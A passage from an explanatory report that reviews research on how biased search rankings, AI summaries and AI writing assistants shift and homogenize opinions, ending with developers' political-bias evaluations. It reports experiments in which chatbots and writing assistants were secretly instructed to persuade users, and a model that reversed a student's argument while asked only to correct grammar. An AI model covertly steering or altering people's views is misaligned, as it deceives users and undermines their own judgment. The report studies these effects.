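| San Diego, light disguise | 68 | 30, then 49 | 63.3% | 28 | 15% |
| San Diego, stronger disguise | 68 | 30, then 41 | 36.7% | 16 | 0% |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 701, then 961 | 37.1% | 19 | 8.6% |
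| India | 2,150 | 728, then 805 | 10.6% | 4 | 0.5% |

VMP is the number of supporters a favoured candidate gains, as a percentage of the number they started with. In the first experiment, the favoured candidates gained 15 supporters, which is 48.4% of their original 31 but 22% of the 68 people involved. In India, the net gain was 77 people out of 2,150. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from Epstein's group, mistakes VMP for the share of people who changed their minds when it describes SEME as shifting the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters".

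The 80% figure comes from moderate Republicans in the American online experiment, who were among the most responsive of many small groups the researchers compared. With so many small groups, some will show extreme figures by chance. In India, conservative women moved slightly away from the candidate their ranking favoured.

To disguise the bias in the rankings, Epstein and Robertson swapped the fourth result with the 27th, which put one link favouring the other side on the first page. In a stronger version of the disguise, they swapped the third result with the 28th. The researchers acknowledge that their figures for how many people noticed the bias are probably too low. To avoid suggesting bias to participants, they asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them, and then looked for mentions of bias in the comments.

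Noticing the bias did not protect people from it. In the American online experiment, vote manipulation power (VMP) was 45.0% among those who noticed the bias and 36.3% among those who did not. Epstein and Robertson suggest that awareness may even strengthen the effect, but only 120 people noticed, and with the margin of error, VMP for that group could be anywhere from about 32% to 58%.

### Warnings, other subjects and answer boxes

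In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the Australian experiment and tested whether warnings would reduce the effect. Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 39.0% without a warning, 22.1% when the page warned of biased rankings and 13.8% with a more detailed warning. People who saw a warning also spent more time on lower-ranked results. Only alternating pages that favored each candidate removed the effect completely.

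Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested opinions on issues rather than candidates. They recruited 1,137 Americans in March 2016 and excluded anyone with strong beliefs about the subject. Biased rankings increased support for the favoured view by 25.0% (about 13 percentage points) on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, by 30.9% (about 15 points) on fracking, and by 17.8% (about 10 points) on whether people are born gay or choose to be.

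When the bias was not disguised, between 29% and 50% of the people who saw biased results noticed it. Many users therefore notice a ranking this lopsided, even when the question is vague. Epstein and Li accurately call their study a close replication, but it had the same lead researcher and used the same search engine, so it is weaker support than a replication by an independent team.

*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) studied the single-answer boxes that Google had placed above its links since 2014 and the spoken replies of assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. These are the closest forerunners of today's AI answers in this line of work. The paper's three experiments had 1,736 American participants and again used Gillard and Abbott as the candidates.

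The answer boxes shifted voting preferences by as much as 38.6%, and people who saw a box searched for less time and clicked fewer results. Asking a simulated Alexa one question shifted preferences by more than 40%, and asking several questions with answers biased the same way shifted them by more than 65%. If the participants had started evenly divided, a 65% increase would take the favoured candidate from 50% support to about 83%.

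These answers were cruder than what a reputable assistant would probably say about an election. One began, "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", and went on to criticize Abbott. People who knew a lot about Australian politics were excluded, and the participants had read only about 150 words on each candidate, so it was reasonable for them to follow the only advice they had. The experiments show that people will accept a blunt recommendation when they know almost nothing else, but provide little evidence of how they would respond to a paragraph that gives both candidates' policies.

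### From mock elections to real ones

The effect is smaller among people who know more about the candidates. In the American online experiment, VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about Gillard and Abbott and 19.3% among those who knew more. Epstein and Robertson ran the Indian experiment partly to answer the objection that people in a mock election aren't casting real votes. It answers part of that objection, because a biased ranking still gained the favoured candidates some support during a real campaign. But VMP was 10.6%, less than a third of the American figure.

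Epstein and Robertson argue that a company could have a much larger effect. When they left out 56 people who had moved against the bias, VMP in India rose from 10.6% to 19.8%. The figures match exactly if those people began as supporters of the favoured candidate and then switched, because leaving them out cuts the number of initial supporters from 728 to 672 but keeps the final number at 805. This calculation counts the supporters the candidate gained and ignores those the candidate lost, so it would give a positive result even if the ranking had no effect and people changed their minds at random. The researchers reply that a search engine would know its users well enough to avoid showing biased results to people who would react against them, but they did not identify those people in advance themselves.

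The rankings were also far more biased than any researchers have documented on Google. Robertson later led the browsing study in which strong Democrats and strong Republicans saw very similar news in their Google results. That finding does not rule out a tilt towards one candidate that everybody sees, but it does not suggest that Google orders its results from those favouring one side to those favouring the other. In 2015, Smithsonian Magazine reported Google's response that it had an interest in delivering unbiased results because its reputation depends on trust.

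Epstein and Li reply that intent does not matter, because a useful ranking has to put something first and so will nearly always favour one view. Epstein's explanation of why people follow the ranking also applies to ordinary searches. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is usually at the top, so people learn to trust whatever is there. He says biased results had less influence after participants had used a search engine that put the answers to simple questions in random positions. Some unintended influence is therefore likely, but a mildly biased ranking would probably change opinions less than a list sorted from one extreme to the other.

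To estimate the largest winning margin that a biased ranking could overturn, Epstein and Robertson proposed this formula for a race with two candidates:

W = i · u · VMP

Here i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. With 60% online, 10% undecided and a VMP of 20%, W is 1.2% of the vote. With the VMP of 10.6% measured in India, W is about 0.6%. Either would have been enough to change the result of the Australian election, which Gillard won by 0.24%. But the formula assumes that every undecided voter with internet access looks up the candidates on the biased search engine, and that the effect lasts until they vote.

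Epstein went much further in his testimony, telling the Senate subcommittee that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016 and could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024 if nobody monitored it. By the time he testified, his group had recruited more than 13,000 voters whose computers sent it the search results and other content they saw. Such records could show that rankings were biased but not whether the bias changed anyone's vote, and the experiments alone cannot support an estimate in millions of votes.

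### Order or exposure

People in the SEME experiments might have changed their opinions because they gave more weight to pages near the top, or because they read only those pages. In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Draws and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They recruited people with mild views on debated topics and showed them search results that were balanced overall but ranked with different degrees of bias. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), who reused the method in *From SERPs to Sound*, describe a list of ten results, five on each side. In the most biased version, all five from one side came first.

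The ranking did not affect how far people's attitudes moved. An exploratory analysis suggested that people instead moved towards the majority view among the results they examined. Epstein and Li list this study among full or partial replications of SEME, although its main result goes against the idea that order matters by itself.

The two sets of results are compatible. Kadoodle spread its 30 results over five pages, and participants spent most of their time on the first, where all or nearly all the links favoured one side. For someone who reads only that page, a biased order is the same as biased content. With ten results, a reader can find links favouring the other side by scrolling a little. Rankings probably influence people mainly by determining what they read.

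If so, experiments on ranking are a limited guide to AI answers, because a reader who stops at the answer has no lower-ranked results to look at. For that reader, what the answer includes matters more than the order it comes in.

### AI summaries on a results page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. (They are a different team from the Xu and colleagues who studied citations in AI Overviews.) In April 2025, they showed 2,004 Americans a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral.

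About a fifth of the participants saw only the results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words, either at the top of the page or in the middle. GPT-4o had written it from the results on the page, with instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms. Participants then rated the subject on a scale from 1 to 6, where higher numbers are more favourable:

| Summary | Average attitude | Standard deviation |
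|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | 1.59 |
| Benefits, at the top | 3.89 | 1.58 |
| Benefits, in the middle | 3.74 | 1.52 |
| Harms, in the middle | 3.17 | 1.58 |
| Harms, at the top | 2.92 | 1.50 |

A summary's content affected attitudes more than its position did. Summaries of benefits raised attitudes by about 0.25 standard deviations, and summaries of harms lowered them by about 0.27. Moving a summary from the middle to the top added 0.17 standard deviations to the effect for harms and 0.10 for benefits, though the benefits result was not statistically significant.

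The most useful part of the design is that the summaries contained no facts that weren't already on the page. Anyone who read the whole page had the same facts about raw milk, with or without a summary, so the effect must have come from selection and emphasis. Selection and emphasis could also let an AI answer narrow what people take in without stating anything false.

Summaries of harms also changed what people said they would do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either. The policy result calls for some caution because the paper says its questions measured support for restrictions, such as limits on selling raw milk, yet the scores fell after people read about harms. The researchers interpret the drop as movement towards the summary, which makes sense only if they reversed the scale.

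The benefit summaries had more influence on people who said they knew little about the subject, as in the SEME experiments. But participants rated their knowledge after reading the page, so the summary may have affected their ratings.

Participants could not click on anything, the web addresses were invented, and most people finished the study in under five minutes. The summaries were also all one-sided by design, whereas a real AI Overview about raw milk would probably mention both the claims about allergies and the risk of *E. coli*. The figure of 0.25 standard deviations is therefore an estimate of a slanted summary's effect in the first few minutes, and most real summaries probably have a smaller effect.

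Wang and colleagues used a setup a little closer to current search pages. They showed 483 people a list of results with a short AI overview and played them an AI-generated podcast on the same topic. The material supported a position, opposed it or was neutral. Attitudes changed more when the podcast came first. They also changed more on moderately controversial questions, such as whether obesity is a disease, than on highly controversial ones, such as abortion. Every results page had an overview, so the experiment cannot isolate the overview's effect.

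These studies all used constructed pages. Leung and Urminsky used live Google results, but varied the search term. The two experiments that altered AI features on live Google pages, one by Agarwal and Sen and the other by Stephanie Wang and colleagues, were well placed to measure opinions, but their main results concern clicks and people's experience of searching. The effect of real AI Overviews on opinions is therefore still largely unknown.

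### One exposure and eight weeks

Epstein and Robertson acknowledged in 2015 that SEME might last only a few hours. They suspected that repeated exposure would make it stronger and more stable, as repeated advertising does for a brand. Epstein's group has since tested this, and *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* concludes that a series of similarly biased experiences can cause increasingly large shifts in opinion.

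The effects measured in everyday use are much smaller. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot that covertly argued against their position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, compared with those of people whose chatbot had no such instructions. The margin of error runs from about zero to 0.069.

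Velez and colleagues found that a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved attitudes about ten times as far as covert nudges did. If small nudges add up, the covert effect should have grown over time, but they found no clear sign that it did.

The effect is small partly because the estimate covers everyone who received the slanted chatbot, including people who rarely discussed anything related to basic income. An AI answer about raw milk reaches people when they want to know about raw milk, so each exposure could have more influence. But most people look up a given subject only occasionally, so eight weeks of scattered remarks resemble ordinary life more closely than fifteen minutes on Kadoodle do.

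Tadepalli (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* AI systems now out-argue champion debaters and professional canvassers in experiments, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable persuasion in the real world. This is a good reason to doubt the largest estimates, though a weaker reason to dismiss slow effects from search, because a gradual change in what millions of people think about fluoridation would be hard to trace to the summaries they had read.

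### Moving opinions without narrowing them

All these experiments were designed to detect whether opinions move, but opinions can move without becoming any less varied. Suppose three people rate raw milk 1, 3 and 5 out of 6:

| What an answer does | Ratings afterwards | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Moves everyone up by one point | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 4 |
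| Moves everyone halfway towards 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Moves everyone halfway towards 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 |

The second and third rows have the same average, but opinions have converged only in the third. In the last row the average has not changed, so a study that compared averages would find no effect even though disagreement had fallen by half.

The general case is also only an illustration, since no experiment has measured w. If everyone moves a fraction w of the way towards the same answer, a, then:

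new opinion = (1 − w) · old opinion + w · a

new variance = (1 − w)² · old variance

If an answer moves everyone 20% of the way to the same point (w = 0.2), the standard deviation of their opinions falls to 80% of its original value, and the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, falls to 64%. Small effects could also build up, so that if 50 answers each moved everyone 2% of the way to the same point, about 13% of the variance would remain. This calculation assumes that the effects don't fade and that friends, newspapers and experience don't make people's opinions diverge again in the meantime. The results from Velez and colleagues give reason to doubt that the effects last.

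Whether a biased ranking narrows opinion depends on which side it favours. The Indian data allow a check. The inverse HHI, applied to the candidates' shares of support, gives the effective number of candidates in each group:

| Candidate the ranking favoured | That candidate's supporters | Effective number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi | 115, then 144 | 2.23, then 2.34 |
| Kejriwal | 183, then 199 | 2.36, then 2.44 |
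| Modi | 430, then 462 | 2.37, then 2.20 |

Modi was well ahead from the start. Rankings that favoured him made preferences more concentrated, while rankings that favoured either of his rivals made them more diverse. The changes are small, and some could be due to chance, but they show why manipulation and narrowing should be measured separately. An AI answer that repeats the majority view is more likely to narrow opinion than one that promotes an unpopular view equally strongly.

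Epstein and Li published standard deviations for each group before and after the search, but did not use them to test for convergence. The spread of opinions increased in all nine groups, including the six that saw biased results. For example, it rose from 2.7 to 3.2 among people who saw results in favour of fracking. This is partly because the researchers had excluded people with strong beliefs, which left more room for opinions to spread out than to converge. The average increase was smaller with biased results (0.33) than with mixed ones (0.57). Biased rankings may therefore have kept opinions closer together than mixed rankings did, but there are too few data to be sure.

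The figures from Xu and colleagues are clearer evidence that opinions moved without converging much. The standard deviation was 1.55 among people who saw summaries of harms and 1.59 in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. If the summaries had moved everyone the same fraction, w, of the way towards the lowest possible rating, the fall in the average would imply a w of about 0.16, and the standard deviation would have fallen to about 1.34. If a random half of the population had seen the benefits and the other half the harms, the overall standard deviation would have been about 1.60, almost the same as with no summary.

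The chatbot in the study by Velez and colleagues argued against each person's view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of basic income towards each other. If opinions had formed a bell curve centred on the line between the two sides, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations towards the middle would have cut the variance by about 5% without changing the average.

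## Whether writing with AI makes texts more alike

People who look something up often write about it afterwards, and what they write becomes a source for others. Suppose a town is debating whether to close its high street to cars. A resident asks an assistant to help write a letter to the council and posts it on a local forum, where neighbours read it and an AI answer may later cite it. If hundreds of residents use the same assistant and their letters come out alike, anyone reading about the closure may find less variety, even if they open many links. Researchers call this growing similarity between texts homogenization.

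*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) sampled more than 5 million web pages and found that the share containing some AI-generated text rose from almost nothing before 2022 to nearly 25% by August 2026. Readers probably see less AI-generated text than that figure suggests, because it was least common on the pages most central to the web's network of links. It was also less common on government and university sites than on commercial ones.

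### What similarity scores measure

Researchers mostly compare texts in four ways:

- Vocabulary: they divide the number of different words, or different phrases, by the total number.
- Word overlap: a score called Rouge-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares it with the texts' length.
- Embeddings: they compare numerical versions of the texts, as some studies of AI answers do.
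- Key points: they list the arguments in each text and count how many are distinct.

These can give very different results. Imagine that three residents write to the council about the high street:

- Ann: "Closing the high street to cars would help local shops, because people on foot stop and browse."
- Bob: "Closing the high street to cars would hurt local shops, because people in cars stop and buy."
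- Carla: "My bakery took more money on the two Sundays they kept the traffic out."

Ann and Bob disagree, but they use 13 of their 17 words in the same order, which gives a Rouge-L score of 0.76. Ann and Carla agree that the closure would be good for shops, but their score is 0.06. A forum full of letters like Ann's and Bob's would be dull but contain both sides of the argument. It would be livelier but one-sided if everyone made Carla's point in their own words. Embeddings would probably link Ann with Carla better, but they might also put Ann close to Bob.

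### The early experiments

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 freelance writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. The writers wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with GPT-3, a base model trained only to continue text, and a third with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When a writer pressed the tab key, the model offered five ways to continue. Each model wrote about a third of the text in the essays it helped with.

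The researchers scored each essay, d, by its average similarity to the other essays on the same topic:

hom(d) = [1 / (n − 1)] · Σ sim(d, d′)

Here n is the number of essays on the topic, and the sum runs over every other essay, d′. They also had a language model summarize each essay as a list of key points, and grouped the points whose wording overlapped.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
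|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of key points (Rouge-L) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, as a share of all | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Writing with InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike, while writing with GPT-3 had no significant effect. The parts people wrote themselves were no less varied, so the extra similarity came from InstructGPT's text. Writing with a model therefore doesn't necessarily make essays more alike. The more likely cause is InstructGPT's training on human feedback, which today's assistants have also had.

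The effect was small. With about seven key points per essay, 100 essays contained about 645 distinct points when written alone and about 600 when written with InstructGPT. The exact numbers depend on how much overlap counts as a match. They are probably too high, because this method would treat Ann's and Carla's arguments as two different points.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some had no help, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. Stories from writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) than stories written without help. The writers who had done worst on a creativity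 test beforehand gained the most.

But the stories in both AI groups were more alike. On a 100-point scale, access to one AI idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the others in its group, and access to five moved it 0.72 points closer. These shifts are small on the full scale but larger relative to the range of the unaided stories, which was only 8.1 points. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers as a group get a narrower set of stories.

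Both experiments compared essays or stories by different people, so they could not show whether AI also narrows the range of one person's ideas. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) tested this by asking each person for many ideas in response to questions such as how to make a jigsaw puzzle more interesting or what would happen if gravity became very weak. The 33 people in the analysis answered two questions with ChatGPT and two with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards for artists with prompts such as "Turn it upside down".

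Different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT. Their average distance from the group's typical idea was 0.24, compared with 0.28 with the cards. The researchers found no difference in how alike the ideas were within each person's own list. People using ChatGPT also had about 15% more ideas, covering 27% more categories, and the number of ideas that nobody else had did not differ significantly.

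The cards are a useful comparison because everybody drew from the same small deck, which could also have pushed people towards the same ideas. Anderson and colleagues suggest the deck didn't have this effect because people had to work out for themselves what a card might mean, such as how to turn a jigsaw upside down, while ChatGPT gave them finished ideas. The sample was small, though, and the group result only just reached statistical significance.

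### Writers in India and the United States

AI can also make groups of people who normally write differently write more alike. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and to email their boss asking for two weeks off. About half the participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

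The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country, but by less. A simple program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, where random guessing would get about 50%. The emails mention no festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, so the suggestions seem to have changed people's style as well as their subjects.

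Indian writers without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, or cooking biryani in the Malabar style with nutmeg. Those using AI described Diwali as a time of family gatherings and happiness, and biryani as having "rich flavors". GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival.

People's choices of subject changed much less than one might expect from these suggestions. Nearly the same proportion of Indian writers chose Christmas without AI (three of 24) as with it (five of 36). The share who wrote about an Indian public figure was 54% without AI and 44% with it, but with so few people this difference could be chance. The similarity results are also less certain than they look, because the statistical tests treated nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent although they came from only 118 people.

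However, Indian writers used a more varied vocabulary with AI than without it, which brought them level with the Americans. Researchers who counted only different words would have concluded that AI made their writing more diverse.

### When the text changes sides

An assistant that makes everyone mention family gatherings changes what people describe, and it could also change what they argue. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds of them had an assistant that suggested how to continue, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

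People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. People wrote 63% of their sentences without help, and the effect was still there among those who spent four to six minutes on the post, so it was not just a result of people accepting whatever the assistant suggested.

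Their opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who wrote with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction and the text by about 0.5, so people were persuaded less than their posts suggested.

Few people noticed the slant. Among those who agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Bhat (2026) offers an explanation in *Reactive Writers*, based on 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging suggestions took up time that people would otherwise have spent thinking of their own points, but they still felt in control because they could edit the result.

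Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave their assistant a strong bias, so they measured what an assistant could do rather than what a typical one does. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) mentions a German study of students writing peer reviews, which found no significant gender bias in either the model's suggestions or the students' text. That finding is reassuring about the assistant they used, but it cannot show whether students would have resisted a biased one.

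Two newer studies tested assistants that weren't told to take a side, and their results seem at first to disagree. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot. About half of those 55 used it heavily, and these heavy users were 68.9% more likely than people without a chatbot to write an essay that took neither side. The light users' essays resembled those of people without a chatbot.

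The experiment assigned access to the chatbot at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Those with no strong view about money may have been more likely to let it write the essay. If so, some of the neutral essays would have been neutral even without it.

The second part of the study avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and compared the students' own revisions with revisions by three recent models. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that mostly went in the same direction. One student argued that America might not be ready because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Some of the shared movement may be a change in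 style rather than argument, because the researchers measured it with embeddings, which reflect both.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI made people sound more extreme rather than more neutral. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating of the proposal, their notes or their full paragraph, and the person could edit the AI's version. More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

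Readers rated writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, when they wrote with AI. But the AI versions were more alike than the originals on 22 of the 29 qualities readers judged, from clarity to the writer's apparent income. The standard deviation for confidence, for example, fell from 24.1 to 20.5, mainly because AI made hesitant writers sound sure of themselves. As with Ann's and Bob's letters, the manner became more uniform while the positions seemed further apart.

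The most likely reason for the disagreement is that only some of the models were told the writer's position. Röttger and colleagues always gave the model some statement of that position, which it then put more forcefully. Someone who asks a chatbot for an essay about money and happiness gives it no position to strengthen. If this is right, a resident who asks for "a letter about the high street" will get a balanced letter, but adding "I'm against closing it" will produce a more forceful one.

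People edited only 23% of the AI versions, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own paragraph 63% of the time. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, a warning that AI might make them sound more extreme had no reliable effect on either rate. Using a different model would not have helped much either, because all three models distorted the writing in the same directions.

### Published writing

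Experiments pay people to write about subjects they may not care about, whereas people who start petitions on the website Change.org have a purpose of their own. In October 2023 the site fully launched a tool that drafts a petition from a short description, but Australians did not get it until eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared Australian petitions from those weeks with ones from the United States, Britain and Canada, adjusting for how the countries' petitions had differed before the launch.

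| | Before the tool | Change due to access |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.240 | +23% |
| Typical length | 110 words | +49% |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.8 | +6% |

Raters judged petitions from people with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive, but these petitions were no more likely to attract signatures or comments. As with the Indian writers, vocabulary became more varied while whole texts became more alike. Because petitioners did not choose when their country got the tool, the timing is good evidence that the tool caused these changes. The researchers estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions in places that had the tool.

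It is less clear what became more alike. Corpus and colleagues compared every petition with every other one from the same country and week, so they might have compared a petition for a pedestrian crossing with one for a library. The higher similarity score could mean that people asked for a narrower range of things, or that they asked for the same range of things in a more similar tone. Longer petitions might also explain some of the increase.

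Other evidence suggests that AI affects the tone of texts more than their content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI left the core content the same but made the writing simpler and more uniform. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found weaker traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts written after language models came into use. The traces weakened further when a model rewrote the abstracts, but the researchers call that effect an upper limit because few authors would have a whole abstract rewritten. *Delving Into PubMed Records* found that certain words and phrases became more common in medical papers after ChatGPT appeared, but papers that share wording can still report opposite results.

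Anyone who simply compared the web before and after ChatGPT could also wrongly conclude that AI assistants started the trend toward more similar text. *Future of AI Models* (2025) found that web text had been growing more similar from year to year since before most people had heard of language models. The paper suggests that older translation and summarizing software was responsible.

The best summary of the overall effect is *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), which combined 61 results from 19 studies. It found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity, which a tendency to publish only positive results did not explain. The increase was larger when people were solving a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, than when they were listing unusual uses for a paperclip. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making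 human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect also appeared in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. A few studies suggested that the effect continued after people stopped using AI, but de Rooij and Biskjaer regard both findings as tentative.

### From similar texts to fewer views

None of these studies followed readers to find out whether they encountered fewer views because writers had used AI. Researchers infer that effect from the similarity of the texts. Röttger and colleagues came closest, because they studied readers as well as writers. In another follow-up, AI versions moved readers' opinions further than human versions did, by about 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. But the researchers measured how persuasive each paragraph was, not how many different arguments a reader encountered.

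The inference is reasonable for people who read a lot about one subject, and for AI systems that draw on many pages at once. It is weaker for someone who reads two or three letters about the high street. That reader would find it hard to notice a loss of 45 points out of 645, and each letter might contain more than it would have without AI. A neutral letter that sets out both sides gives its reader two views instead of one, although a tenth such letter would add very little.

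Similarity scores also treat all lost content alike. If twenty letters stop repeating that traffic is noisy, readers lose nothing. But if Carla asks an assistant to improve her letter and it replaces her takings on two Sundays with a sentence about "vibrant local businesses", the council loses evidence only she could supply. AI appears to remove this sort of detail. The Diwali essays lost their references to rituals, petition titles on Change.org became less specific, and the models that revised the student essays cut pronouns by 40–60% as they replaced personal experience with general argument.

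A direct test would be to give some readers ten AI-assisted texts on a proposal and others the ten texts the same people wrote alone, then ask everyone to list the arguments they had read. The paragraphs Röttger and colleagues collected would suit this test well because they include both versions from about 45 people on each of 100 proposals.

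## How a developer could test an assistant for narrowing

Unlike outsiders, a company that runs an assistant can study narrowing by changing the answers for some users but not others and seeing what those users click on and ask next. But the best-known tests large developers have published measure political bias, and they score only the text of the answers.

### What developers publish

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five wordings run from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". A language model grades each answer from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more bias, and penalizes five faults:

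- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the assistant's own
- covering one side when several views are legitimate and the user didn't ask for only one
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes answers to nonpolitical requests, such as fixing code or rewording an email. If one response in 100 were about politics, up to 1% of those could be biased.

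One-sided coverage is the fault closest to narrowing, but OpenAI's test can't measure how much the wording of a question narrows the answer. The mildly liberal question on immigration is why conservatives oppose immigrants at the southern border, and the mildly conservative one is what an open border would cost. These questions are about different things, so good answers would differ regardless of slant. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, so the scores don't measure which websites people see.

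Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded responses to 1,350 pairs on 150 topics for even-handedness (whether both requests got equally thorough help), opposing perspectives (whether a response acknowledged the other side) and refusals:

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged the other side | Refused |
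|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. Anthropic tested these two without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), while the models in the table had theirs. Claude's system prompt included instructions on even-handedness, and Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. Small gaps between companies' scores therefore mean little. Anthropic, which measured the Gemini score, is also a competitor of Google.

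Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed on 94% of pairs but acknowledged the other side in only 35% of responses. A model can argue equally well for both sides and still give each user only one, because ordinary users don't see both halves of a pair. One side is often what the user wants, since many of the requests are for persuasive essays.

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which Anthropic used as graders, agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. However, two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. The two graders differed most over Llama 4's responses. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

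Newer models score so high on this test that it can show little further improvement. In Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests to write humorous political stories or to convince the user of something, which most people don't use to look things up.

Meta reported three measures for Llama 4 in 2025: how often it refused debated topics, whether it refused one side more than the other, and how often it showed a strong political lean. Interest.co.nz reported that unequal refusals were below 1% and that Llama 4 leaned strongly about half as often as its predecessor. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) quotes Meta as saying that refusals had fallen from 7% to below 2%. Anthropic measured a 9% refusal rate in its own test, presumably because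 it used different requests, so a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which requests were tested. Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI told Axios that he didn't know why Meta would advertise fewer refusals, since refusals help make a model usable for many people. A refusal gives users no views, but it may lead them to look elsewhere.

Suppose a million people ask an assistant whether schools should ban phones, and each gets the same two arguments for a ban and the same two against. The answer could do very well on all of these tests, but they would not detect that everyone had read the same four arguments, or whether any of them went on to read something else.

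### Covering the reasonable views

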